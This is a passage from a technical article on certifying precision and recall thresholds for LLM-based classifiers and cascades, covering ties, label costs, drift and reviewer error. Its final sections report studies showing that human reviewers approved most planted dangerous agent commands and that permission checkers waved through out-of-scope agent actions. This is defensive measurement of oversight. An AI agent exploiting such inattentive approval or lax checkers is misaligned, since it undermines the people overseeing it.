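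With the six-score example as the labelled sample, a precision target of 90% and $\delta=0.05$, each of the six thresholds needs a $p$ of at most $0.05/6\approx 0.0083$ to pass. At 0.98, the system flags 100 cases with 2 errors, which gives $p\approx 0.002$, so this threshold passes. At 0.95, it flags 400 cases with 62 errors, more than the 40 that 90% precision would allow, so this threshold fails, as do all the lower ones.

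A threshold passes this test exactly when the upper confidence limit on its error rate is no higher than the target allows, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For the top threshold in the example, the limit is about 8.4%, so the operator can rely on a precision of at least 91.6%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe *fixed-sequence testing*, which needs no correction. It tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from the strictest down, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full 5%, because the method can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes. However, it can stop too early when few cases have the highest scores. If the model had also given 20 cases a score of 0.99, all of them positive, $p$ would be 0.12 at that threshold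 and testing would stop before reaching 0.98. In an experiment on image classification, the researchers excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 cases.

### How many labels a precision target needs

With no errors in the sample, $p$ is simply $(1-\alpha)^n$. To certify 95% precision at 95% confidence, the operator needs $0.95^n\le 0.05$, which takes at least 59 flagged cases without a single error. Each error in the sample raises the number:

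| Precision target | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These numbers are for a single threshold. With a Bonferroni correction for six, the 59 cases become 94.

The top threshold in the example has 98% precision in the sample, but two errors in 100 cases are too many to certify 95% precision. An operator should label more flagged cases before giving up on the target. This takes relatively little extra work, since precision depends only on flagged cases and reviewers may be labelling those anyway.

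Very strict targets can be unreachable simply because there are too few labels. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tested 23 configurations on 2,326 answers. When the researchers split the answers into halves with no questions in common, neither half could certify a risk of 0.5%. At 95% confidence with a Bonferroni correction for 23 candidates, certifying that risk would take 1,224 accepted answers without an error, and half of 2,326 is only 1,163.

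Certification can also reduce automation sharply. With 500 labels and a risk target of 5%, certified thresholds let GPT-6 Luna handle 24% of English requests on average, compared with 59% at a fixed threshold of 0.9. The 24% average includes samples in which no threshold passed.

### What ties change

Tied scores allow a less strict correction, provided the operator tests only thresholds that flag different sets of cases. MAPIE, an open-source Python library that implements these tests, tests 100 thresholds by default, from 0 to 0.99. In the example, these produce only six different non-empty flagged sets. Correcting for 100 thresholds instead of six lowers the Bonferroni limit on $p$ from 0.0083 to 0.0005, and the threshold of 0.98 no longer passes. MAPIE's default correction, Bonferroni-Holm, starts with the same limit. The operator can avoid this by using only the distinct scores from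 earlier, unlabelled cases as thresholds.

The disadvantage is that the certified threshold may be much stricter than the target requires, as in the example. With continuous scores, more labels would let the certified threshold move closer to the target. Here, more labels would leave the same choice between a precision of 98% and one of 84.5%. Breaking ties at random adds operating points in between, but they are hard to certify with a sample this small. Adding 20 of the 300 cases at 0.95, with 4 errors among them, would raise $p$ from 0.002 to 0.038, which is above all of these Bonferroni limits.

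Certified systems are often stricter than necessary even without large tied groups. In the experiment with 23 configurations, when the goal was maximum coverage, the configuration most often certified for a risk of 1% had a risk of 0.18% on new cases, and the one for 1.5% had 0.54%. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* compares certified thresholds with the usual choice, using simulated, continuous scores. The usual choice never abstained and reached 80.6% precision on new cases, just above the 80% target. The certified thresholds reached 87.3% but abstained on 8% of cases, and the extra safety margin turned out to be unnecessary.

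If no threshold passes, MAPIE raises an error when the operator tries to use the classifier. This can mean that the sample is too small or that the target is impossible, and an operator can partly tell these apart with a formula from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). If the error rate without deferral is $\mu$ and the target is a lower rate $\alpha$, any method must defer at least a share

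$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the cases, however good its scores. The accept-or-defer rule in the example has an error rate of 5.84% with no deferral, so a target of 1% requires deferring at least 4.9%. The best available threshold defers 21%. For a target of 0.5%, the minimum is 5.4%, but no threshold reaches the target at all, because of the folding described earlier. The formula can therefore rule targets out but cannot show that the scores at hand will reach them.

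A threshold can also pass certification while accepting too few cases to be useful. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) addresses this by certifying a minimum acceptance rate together with the risk.

### Why recall allows a simpler rule than precision

A stricter threshold never increases recall, but it can lower precision or raise risk. Under the accept-or-defer rule in the example, relaxing the strictest threshold by one step lowers risk from 2.0% to 0.94%, because many easy negatives dilute the errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which certifies answers that several models give to medical questions, warns that a method can accept too many or too few questions if it ignores that a stricter threshold can raise risk.

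With a risk target of 1.5%, fixed-sequence testing from the strictest threshold would fail on the first test and stop. Testing all four thresholds with a Bonferroni correction would certify the second one, whose 74 errors in 7,900 cases are far below the about 118 that the target allows. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes another remedy, which replaces the risk at each threshold with the highest risk at that threshold or any stricter one. The second threshold's risk would then count as 2.0%, and the operator would wrongly conclude that 1.5% is unreachable.

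For recall, the operator can use the simpler rule that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed for errors that only fall as a system becomes more cautious. Here, caution means a lower flagging threshold. Suppose that $m(t)$ of $n$ labelled positives score below the threshold $t$. The rule chooses the highest threshold with

$$\frac{m(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

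The added 1 counts the next positive as if the system had missed it. With the example's 500 positives and $\alpha=0.05$, a threshold of 0.70 gives $43/501\approx 8.6\%$ and fails, while 0.30 gives $13/501\approx 2.6\%$ and passes.

The rule can work with as few as 19 labelled positives if the threshold misses none of them, but it guarantees the target only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn, so any one deployed threshold can fall short. In an experiment on finding polyps in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on missed pixels and repeated the calibration 1,000 times. On average, 9.87% of pixels were missed, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the repetitions would have exceeded the limit, although part of that spread comes from the test images. An operator who deploys one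 threshold for months should prefer the tests in *Learn then Test*, which limit the chance that that threshold misses the target.

Ties make the average rule conservative too. The proof that it stays close to the target assumes the error rate doesn't jump at any threshold, but in the example the rate of missed positives jumps from 8.4% to 2.4%. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang et al., 2025) gives the labelled cases random weights during calibration. This makes the estimated error rate change more smoothly, but a simple threshold still accepts or rejects tied cases as a group.

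### Positives hidden in the lowest group

Certifying recall takes many labels because the operator has to know how many positives the system missed. Suppose the operator wants to certify 95% recall at the threshold of 0.30, where the system finds 488 of the 500 positives. Only the positives in a random sample of all cases provide evidence about recall, so the numbers in the table above still apply but now count labelled positives. Finding 59 positives takes about 1,200 random labels at 5% prevalence and about 5,900 at 1%.

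Even a sample of 59 positives would usually fail, because at the true recall of 97.6% it would include at least one miss 76% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing, the operator needs about 340 positives, which requires labeling about 6,800 random cases at 5% prevalence.

Using the labels that reviewers produce reduces the additional labeling needed. If they check all 2,500 flagged cases and find 488 positives, recall is at least 95% as long as the other 7,500 cases contain no more than 25. The operator can be 95% confident of this if a random sample of about 815 of those cases contains no positives. But the 7,500 cases actually contain 12 positives, so a sample of that size has only about a one-in-four chance of containing none. For a four-in-five chance of certifying 95% recall at the same confidence level, the operator would need to label about 3,150 of the 7,500 cases, which is more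 than the system flagged.

*Importance sampling* tries to reduce this cost by labelling promising cases more often. Each label then counts in proportion to the number of cases it represents, so the estimates stay unbiased. Kang and colleagues sample cases in proportion to the square root of their score, and they prove that this minimises the variance of an estimated count of positives if the scores are calibrated. They also draw a tenth of the sample uniformly in case the scores are misleading. Here is what 1,000 labels would find on average in the example:

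| Score | Cases | Labels, uniform | Positives found | Labels, square root | Positives found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100 | 10 | 9.8 | 27 | 26.6 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 30 | 24 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 8 | 52 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 400 | 40 | 4 | 92 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 1,500 | 150 | 3 | 232 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 7,500 | 750 | 1.2 | 517 | 0.8 |

Importance sampling finds 126 positives instead of 50, which helps a great deal in comparing the upper thresholds. But it finds even fewer of the positives in the lowest group, which determine whether recall is above 95%. All 7,500 cases in that group have the same score, so the method cannot favour the more suspicious ones. A finer score would make this possible if it ranked those cases well.

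Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, prove that this problem is general. When a dataset has few positives, no method that samples higher scores more often can guarantee a recall target on every dataset and still keep precision high. They therefore let users relax the guarantee by ignoring score ranges where positives are rarer than a chosen minimum. In the example, a minimum of 1% would exclude the lowest group, where 0.16% of items are positive, and the guarantee would no longer cover its 12 positives. This may be acceptable when searching customer reviews, but I would not accept it for dangerous content, where the few unusual cases that the model scores as harmless may be the most important.

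### Cascades in data processing

Database researchers developed many of these methods for queries that a language model must answer row by row, such as finding all contracts that mention a certain law. A small model scores every row, and a large model or a person supplies the labels used to set the threshold. In one test, Kang and colleagues looked for 50 hummingbird images among 50,000 images. Buying 1,000 human labels cost about $80, compared with $4,000 for labelling every image.

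Their method relies on a normal approximation that becomes exact only as the sample grows. Zeighami and colleagues found cases where it missed the target more than 75% of the time, though the user had allowed only 10%. Their own method for precision targets, BARGAIN, starts at the highest threshold and labels random cases above it until a test shows the threshold meets the target, then moves to the next one down. It stops when the labels run out and returns the last threshold that passed. The test remains valid however often BARGAIN checks it. Because BARGAIN uses no labels on cases far below the threshold, it achieved up to 118% higher recall than the earlier method at the same precision target.

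A cascade can also send the difficult rows themselves to the large model. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) describes such a system for the data company Snowflake, in which the large model decides the rows that score between two thresholds. In the example, the earlier review band from 0.10 to 0.98 would send 2,400 rows to the large model. If its answers are right, precision is 99.6% and recall is 97.6%, a combination that no single threshold comes near. An operator who can pay for enough calls to the large model therefore rarely has to declare a target unreachable.

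However, these guarantees treat the large model's answers as the truth. If the large model misapplies a moderation rule, the certificate only shows that the small model's answers match those errors. Liskowski and Schmaus also note that users may not know in advance which targets are achievable on their data. One of Snowflake's two algorithms falls back on a balanced threshold when the precision and recall targets conflict, and the other replaces targets with a single trade-off between errors and the cost of calls. I think a plain failure message would better serve an operator with a legal or contractual target.

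### When future cases differ from the sample

Certification assumes that future cases resemble the sample and go through the same model and prompt. Kang and colleagues showed what happens otherwise by choosing thresholds on fully labelled data and applying them to altered data, with a target of 95%:

| Change | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fog added to photographs | 77% | 54% |
| Street video from another day | 89% | 89% |

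Using new labels from the altered data, their method averaged between 96% and 100% in the same four tests.

A change in prevalence alone can invalidate a precision certificate. If the share of positives in the example fell from 5% to 1%, with recall and the false positive rate unchanged, precision at the top threshold would drop from 98% to about 90%. A recall certificate would still hold after this change.

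Coarse scores are especially vulnerable to changes in the model. Suppose an update lowers the scores of 300 cases from 0.95 to 0.90. The ranking has hardly changed, but a threshold of 0.95 now flags 100 cases instead of 400, and recall drops from 67.6% to 19.6%. Precision rises from 84.5% to 98%, so an operator who monitors only precision would see an improvement. If the update instead raised those scores to 0.98, the threshold certified for 90% precision would achieve only 84.5%. With a continuous score, a shift of 0.05 would usually affect only the cases near the threshold.

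Prompt wording can cause such shifts. When Kim and Kang changed the context in which they read token probabilities, most of the resulting shift in scores came from changes to the instruction, not from the position of the answer. The ranking of answers also changed, so adjusting the threshold alone would not restore the earlier performance. They found the shift in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

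Replacing the model can change which thresholds are available. By Sun and colleagues' counts, an operator who moved from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5-nano would have gone from seven acceptance levels to one on both MNLI and PubMedQA.

Repeated runs of the same model can also give a case different scores, but this threatens a certificate less. If the model scores each case once, both in the sample and in use, the error rate the operator measured already includes this random variation.

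The first precaution is to fix the model version and the prompt. A certificate applies only to the configuration that the operator tested, and *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) states that certificates for several configurations give no joint guarantee. Fixing the version keeps the model from changing, but the cases it classifies can still change, and the operator can use that version only while the provider keeps it available.

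An operator can also store a labelled test set and run it through the system at regular intervals. In a set of 1,000 cases like those in the example, about 30 would score 0.95, so it would be obvious if that group disappeared. Rerunning the set requires no new labels, but it cannot reveal new kinds of violation, since the cases stay the same. Counting how many live cases receive each score can catch some of what the test set misses, and it needs no labels. A fall from 400 flagged cases to 100 is a clear warning, though it doesn't show whether the model or the content has changed.

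Only fresh labels can renew the certificate, and renewing it often creates another repeated-testing problem. If each weekly certificate has a 5% chance of being wrong, two or three could be wrong each year. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) avoids this with an *anytime-valid* limit on risk, which holds across all checks at once. The system recomputes the limit over a moving window of recent cases. A shorter window lets the system react faster but contains fewer labels, so the limit is looser and the system has to defer more cases.

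Renewing a precision certificate takes little extra work if reviewers already check every flagged case. Renewing one for recall requires new labels for unflagged cases, about 3,150 in the example for an 80% chance of passing. An operator would probably certify recall only occasionally and monitor the sizes of the tied groups between certifications.

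## Whether finer scores improve the decisions

A finer score can help an operator in two ways. It adds operating points, so the system can meet a target that falls between two thresholds. It may also sort the cases within a tied group, so that the system flags the cases more likely to be positive first. Breaking ties at random provides only the first benefit, so researchers who favour extra queries or token probabilities have to show that their scores order tied cases better than chance.

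### What a coin can reach

On an ROC plot, the 300 cases at 0.95 in the six-score example span a rectangle. Its width is their share of all negatives (60 of 9,500, or 0.63%) and its height is their share of all positives (240 of 500, or 48%). A threshold of 0.98 gives the lower left corner, and a threshold of 0.95 gives the upper right corner.

Flagging a random share of the group moves the system along the diagonal between these corners. Provost and Fawcett note that this diagonal lies halfway between the most optimistic and the most pessimistic order of the tied cases. A perfect order would follow the left edge to the top before turning right. Randomly mixing more classifiers doesn't get around this limit. *FROC* (2024) shows that a mixture of three classifiers can reach any point inside the triangle formed by their ROC points, but none outside it.

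A score with real information can rise above the diagonal. Suppose three scores each split the group into a top 200 and a bottom 100, and the system flags the top 200 along with the 100 cases at 0.98:

| Order within the group | Positives in the top 200 | Recall | False positive rate | Coin's recall at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 180 | 55.6% | 0.23% | 35.6% |
| Random | 160 | 51.6% | 0.44% | 51.6% |
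| Misleading | 150 | 49.6% | 0.55% | 59.6% |

All three add the same number of operating points, so a measure of resolution doesn't distinguish them. They also barely differ in the area under the whole ROC curve, because the rectangle covers only 0.3% of the plot. The informative order raises the total area by only about 0.0006, but at a precision of at least 90%, it raises recall from 32% to 56%, as in the earlier example of asking ten more questions about this group.

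Whether a group contains anything to sort depends on the data. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, split the expected squared error of a score into three parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{calibration loss}+\text{grouping loss}+\text{irreducible loss}.$$

Grouping loss arises when cases share a score but have different true probabilities. If the group at 0.95 has a recalibrated score of 0.80, its squared error is $0.8\times 0.2=0.16$. If 200 of its cases are really positive with probability 0.9 and the other 100 with probability 0.6, the grouping loss is

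$$\tfrac{2}{3}(0.9-0.8)^2+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.6-0.8)^2=0.02,$$

and a finer score could remove at most that much. If every case had a probability of 0.8, the grouping loss would be zero and no score could beat the coin.

The researchers asked Mistral-7B for the birth years of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how well repeated answers agreed. Confidence matched accuracy closely overall and for American and French people, but very poorly for almost all Indian and Chinese people. An operator could therefore separate some tied cases using facts already on file, without calling the model again. But the gain may be small. For probabilities that two 7-billion-parameter models wrote out, the estimated grouping loss was between 0.004 and 0.096, while calibration loss was between 0.57 and 1.44. The grouping loss figures are lower bounds because the method detects only differences between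 its chosen subgroups.

### More digits without more information

Asking for three decimals worsened the ranking in every combination that Sun and colleagues tried. For Llama 3.1 70B on MNLI, for example, PR-AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.822. They call the extra digits noise, but the request probably also changed the leading digits or the labels. If the models had kept their usual scores and added a random third decimal, only the order within tied groups would have changed, which would barely affect PR-AUC. For it to fall this far, cases must have moved between groups.

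Beyazit and colleagues found a similar loss when they told R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in more detail how to calculate its score. Besides the three prompts described earlier, they tried two that prescribed the formula, either a weighted sum or a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve.

| Prompt | Distinct values | Granularity of recall | PR-AUC | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses features and a formula | 28 | 0.188 | 0.775 | 0.792 |
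| Also numerical feature values | 89 | 0.117 | 0.713 | 0.748 |
| Also explicit weights | 179 | 0.050 | 0.633 | 0.663 |
| Weighted sum prescribed | 120 | 0.081 | 0.647 | 0.678 |
| Weighted sum with S-curve prescribed | 128 | 0.063 | 0.666 | 0.689 |

Drawing straight lines between distant points may inflate the first PR-AUC value, but this method is valid on an ROC curve, and the ROC area fell just as clearly. A plausible reason for the drop is that the model makes up new features and weights for each case, so two scores of 0.83 can come from different formulas and mean different things. Ranking recovered slightly when the prompt fixed the type of formula, which fits this explanation.

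Milder requests for finer scores did less harm. On the 11 datasets combined, asking Claude 3.0 Sonnet for two decimals raised the number of distinct values from 15 to 41, left PR-AUC at 0.72 and lowered the ROC area from 0.77 to 0.74. Asking for a coarse probability and then a correction of at most 0.03 gave 45 values and raised the ROC area to 0.80. This was the best result from changing only the output format, but when the ROC area was calculated for each dataset and averaged, it was 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the plain prompt. On film reviews, a scale up to 1,000 produced 11 distinct values, the same number as a scale from 0 to 1. Dai and Wang's best scale was 0–20, so their small improvement came from offering the model fewer numbers.

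### Why jitter appeared to do nothing

Sun and colleagues also tested whether noise could replace the ten sub-questions. They added random amounts, or *jitter*, to the written scores and measured coverage again. Coverage stayed the same in 17 of the 18 combinations. They conclude that the sub-questions help because of what the answers mean.

In theory, jitter should often have raised coverage, because it lets the system accept a random part of a tied group when accepting the whole group would exceed the risk limit. With a 5% limit, the accept-or-defer rule in the six-score example accepts 8,100 cases with 194 errors. The next group has 1,900 cases with 390 errors, and the system can accept about 72% of them at random, which raises coverage from 81% to about 95%.

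A coin can't help in two situations. In the first, the system already meets the limit at full coverage. This can't explain the result at a 5% limit, because even the most accurate combination was right on only 93% of cases. At a 10% limit, it would apply to eight of the 25 combinations. The paper reports coverage at both limits but doesn't specify which one the jitter test used. In the second situation, even the most confident group exceeds the limit, so there are no extra correct answers to offset additional errors. This is true of GPT-5-nano, which gave every case the same confidence and was right on 62% to 66% of them, and it may be true of other weak models.

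Even then, coverage should have changed a little, because the researchers chose the best threshold on the test cases themselves. With jittered scores and exact thresholds, they could have set it just before the first error in the random order, which would usually give coverage slightly above zero.

The likelier explanation is the fixed set of 200 thresholds, combined with the width of the jitter, which the paper doesn't state. If the thresholds are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, including both ends, the ones on either side of 0.95 are about 0.9497 and 0.9548. Jitter of at most 0.0002 in either direction leaves every case at 0.95 between them, so the system accepts the same cases as before. Jitter of up to 0.02 would spread those cases across eight thresholds. The same set of thresholds made temperature scaling look like a large improvement, although scaling didn't change the order of the cases.

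The experiment therefore doesn't show that noise is useless for reaching a target. Beyazit and colleagues added noise that filled the whole gap up to the next score, and this made many more recall targets reachable. A fairer control would use noise of that width, allow exact thresholds, and average over many draws. Any coverage the sub-questions gained over that control would come from better sorting.

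### Evidence of better sorting

In the most striking result in favour of finer scores, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that a system using Qwen3-32B's written confidence had to reject 39.7% of film reviews to reach 98% accuracy. With verbalization logprobs, which weight the written digits by their token probabilities, it had to reject only 28.1%.

Rejecting tied reviews at random would have worked at least as well as using the digit probabilities. With the written confidence alone, the system could reject either 205 reviews for 97.9% accuracy or 345 for 98.7%. That implies about 14 errors among the accepted reviews at the first threshold and 7 at the second, so the 140 tied reviews in between contained about 7 errors. Rejecting a random 22 to 24 of them in addition to the first 205 would raise accuracy to 98% on average, with about 26% of all reviews rejected. The operator does benefit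 from the saving of 11.6 percentage points, but it isn't evidence that the digit probabilities sorted the tied reviews.

The researchers also argue that the two scores differ meaningfully because their rank correlation averaged 0.89, but random tie-breaking could account for most of the shortfall from 1. If a share $p$ of the cases have the same score, breaking that tie at random gives a correlation of at most about $\sqrt{1-p^3}$, which is 0.94 when $p$ is one half. Smaller groups of tied cases lower it further. The increase in ROC area from 0.661 to 0.670 is better evidence, because random tie-breaking leaves that area unchanged on average.

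Other sources of information helped more. When GPT-4o gave two texts the same grade, its token probabilities ranked the better one higher 72% of the time. For Claude on the combined datasets, averaging 20 written probabilities and adding uniform noise both closed most of the gaps in recall, but PR-AUC was higher with averaging (0.78) than with noise (0.72).

Part of that advantage may come from pooling 11 different tasks. One threshold can work for both heart disease and film reviews only if a score of 0.9 means the same thing for each, and more answers may help make the scores comparable. On the individual datasets, no method was consistently best. Noise did about as well as 20 repeated labels for Nova Pro, and about as well as the model's own token probabilities for Qwen. Five of those datasets have only about 250 cases, so small differences would be hard to detect.

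Sun and colleagues found less support for finer scores when they compared areas under the risk-coverage curve, where smaller is better. The single written score won in 12 of the 25 combinations and the calibrated sub-question score in 10, with three ties. The finer score tended to lose more with more accurate models, but they treat this correlation (0.44) as exploratory because the combinations share models and datasets. The finer score's clearest win was with a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B on MNLI, where it reduced the area from 0.257 to 0.099.

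The regression on sub-questions changes the predicted labels as well as the scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer scores. Llama 3.1 8B by itself labeled only 66% of the MNLI cases correctly, so much of its gain could come from better labels. With a strong model, the new weights can worsen a ranking that was already good.

An operator can avoid most of that damage by keeping the written label and score and using the finer score only to order ties:

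$$s'=s+\varepsilon u,$$

where $u$ is the finer score, scaled from 0 to 1, and $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the smallest gap between written scores. (Under the accept-or-defer rule, the operator would do the same with $q$ and a finer estimate of whether the label is right.) Cases from different groups then can't change places. If $u$ carries no information, the result is no worse on average than a coin, though a misleading $u$ could still do harm within a group. The price is that $u$ can't correct mistakes in the order of the groups. Sun and colleagues did not test this combination.

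### When a few thresholds are enough

An operator who minimises expected cost may not need more operating points at all, since, without further information, one action is best for a whole tied group. Provost and Fawcett show this on the ROC plot, where all points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line with slope

$$\frac{\text{cost of a false positive}\times\text{share of negatives}}{\text{cost of a false negative}\times\text{share of positives}}.$$

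The best operating point is where the best such line touches the convex hull. This point is a corner, which an existing threshold reaches, unless the line is parallel to an edge. In that case, every mixture along the edge performs equally well.

In the six-score example, a threshold of 0.90 is best when a false positive is between 0.11 and 0.67 times as harmful as a missed violation. The best threshold is 0.95 when that ratio is between 0.67 and 4, and 0.98 when it is between 4 and 49. Few operators know the ratio precisely enough to need more score levels.

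Precision targets limit the average error rate, which can hide individual decisions that are much more likely to be wrong. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022), in *The edge of discovery*, study the same problem in statistical testing, where researchers often limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. In some simulations that met this limit, the last discovery on the list was false more than 30% of the time. They argue that each discovery should be worth making on its own. If a false discovery does $\omega$ times as much harm as a true one does good, each discovery's probability of being false must be at most $1/(1+\omega)$.

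At 90% precision, the coin adds 80 cases from the group at 0.95, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. In the following table, net benefit is true positives minus $\omega$ times false positives. The finer score is the informative one from the first table, and the first and last rows use the best choice for each $\omega$.

| System | $\omega=2$ | $\omega=4$ | $\omega=6$ | $\omega=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
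| Written score, best threshold | 214 | 90 | 86 | 80 |
| Coin, at 90% precision | 126 | 90 | 54 | 0 |
| Informative finer score | 234 | 190 | 146 | 80 |

The coin never does better than the best threshold. The last column shows the problem with deriving a 90% precision target from the belief that a false positive does nine times as much harm as a true positive does good. The coin meets that target exactly but leaves a net benefit of zero, whereas stopping at 0.98 leaves 80. With a fixed penalty for false positives, finer scores can help, but only if they change the best action for part of the group, which happens here when $\omega$ is between 1.5 and 9.

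Fine control is more valuable when the limit is set externally. If a contract requires 90% precision and rewards every violation found, the 64 extra true positives from the coin flip are worth having, and the contract allows the 16 extra false positives. Similarly, if a fixed number of reviewers are already on shift, having them review a random half of a tied group is better than leaving them idle.

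### Testing the score inside one tied group

Comparisons over a whole dataset can miss the effect, so the operator should test the finer score on the cases tied at the written score where the target falls. The test checks whether labelled positives in that group tend to have higher finer scores than labelled negatives.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for whether doctors know something that an algorithm doesn't. They pair patients whose data are identical or nearly identical, swap the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and check how often the swapped decisions fit the outcomes as well as the real ones. In emergency-room records of patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, the doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. Likewise, a finer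 score could have a lower PR-AUC than the written score and still be useful for breaking the written score's ties. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, prove that using human judgment to separate cases that look identical to an algorithm can improve on any feasible algorithmic prediction.

For a tied group the test is simpler, because the written scores match exactly:

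1. Label a random sample from the group, leaving out any cases used to fit the finer score.
2. Compute the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher finer score, counting ties as half. This is the ROC area within the group, and it equals the fraction of the group's rectangle that lies below the curve.
3. Shuffle the finer scores among the sampled cases 999 times and recompute the share each time. If fewer than 50 shuffles do at least as well as the real order, the score probably carries information.

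A coin has an expected area of 0.5, and the informative score in the example has 0.71. With $m$ positives and $n$ negatives, the standard deviation of the area under random order is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

In a group that is 80% positive, about 80 labels give a four-in-five chance of detecting an area under the ROC curve of 0.70. An area of 0.60 takes about 320 labels, and 0.53, roughly what the digit probabilities seemed to achieve on tied cases, would take about 3,600. An advantage that small may not justify the labelling. The 140 tied film reviews included only about 7 errors, too few to distinguish even an area of 0.65 from chance.

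An operator who already breaks ties at random can collect these labels during normal work, as long as people review the flagged cases. In the precision example, the system flags a random 80 of the 300 tied cases in each batch of 10,000, so four batches provide 320 labels.

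## What threshold control is worth when reviewers are limited

The recall figures so far count a violation as found once the classifier flags it. When people make the final decision, they also have to recognise it. If the classifier has recall $r$ and reviewers catch a share $h$ of the violations they receive, then

$$\text{recall of the whole system}=r\,h.$$

In the six-score example, a threshold of 0.95 sends reviewers 400 cases and has a recall of 67.6%. If they catch 90% of the violations among those cases, the system catches 60.8%, or 304 of 500. A threshold of 0.70 raises the classifier's recall to 91.6% but sends reviewers 1,000 cases. If the extra work tires them and they catch only 70%, the system catches 64.1%, or 321 violations, which is about 16 more for two and a half times the caseload. If their catch rate fell below 66%, the system would catch fewer violations at the lower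 threshold than at the higher one.

Reviewers may also uphold wrong flags. If they uphold 10% of them at both thresholds, 98% of removals are correct at a threshold of 0.95 but only 86% at 0.70, because the lower threshold sends reviewers 542 harmless posts instead of 62.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the same relation for US food-assistance payments. At baseline, the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. When people check only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions can reach the target if either rate falls to 60%. If ordinary review of unflagged cases continues, 25 can reach it when the AI's rate falls to 60%, and 24 can when the reviewers' rate does.

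### Thresholds for reviewers who make mistakes

The price-based thresholds in the first section assumed that reviewers are always right. Suppose instead that they catch a share $h$ of violations and never uphold a wrong flag. With $R$ for the cost of a review, $A$ for a wrongful removal and $B$ for a missed violation, reviewing a post with score $s$ has an expected cost of $R+s(1-h)B$. Leaving it up costs $sB$ and removing it costs $(1-s)A$. Review is the cheapest choice between

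$$\frac{R}{hB}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{A-R}{A+(1-h)B}.$$

At the earlier prices of one dollar per review, four per wrongful removal and ten per missed violation, the review band shrinks from both sides as reviewers get worse:

| Share of violations that reviewers catch | Scores worth reviewing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 to 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| 35% or less | none |

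An operator who sets thresholds by price therefore needs an estimate of $h$ as much as calibrated scores.

### A study of people approving commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a measurement of $h$ for people who review a coding agent's commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier, described in an earlier section, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

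Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the classifier had only flagged commands and these testers, no more attentive than before, had decided which to stop, together they would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%. If the testers had instead reviewed the commands the classifier let through, they would have caught 6 of its 116 misses, about 5%. At the prices above, reviewers like these would not be worth their cost at any score.

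The study's conditions limit how well this result generalizes. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes could not harm their own projects. They saw every routine prompt because no classifier had filtered the prompts first. Anthropic gives no false alarm rates for the experiment, so part of the gap could come from the classifier being stricter. The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that the permission checkers of three widely used agents wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the scope of the user's request.

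Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop could reflect fatigue or differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

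Evidence from ordinary use supports this. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they push back on some kinds of request. The content of prompts may matter as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems caused by agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect, such as a request to run a setup script whose contents the user could not see, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

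### How the mix of cases changes the reviewer

A reviewer has a threshold too. Signal detection theory, the standard model for such decisions, separates a person's ability to tell violations from harmless cases, $d'$, from their reluctance to say "violation", written here as $b$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative bell curve,

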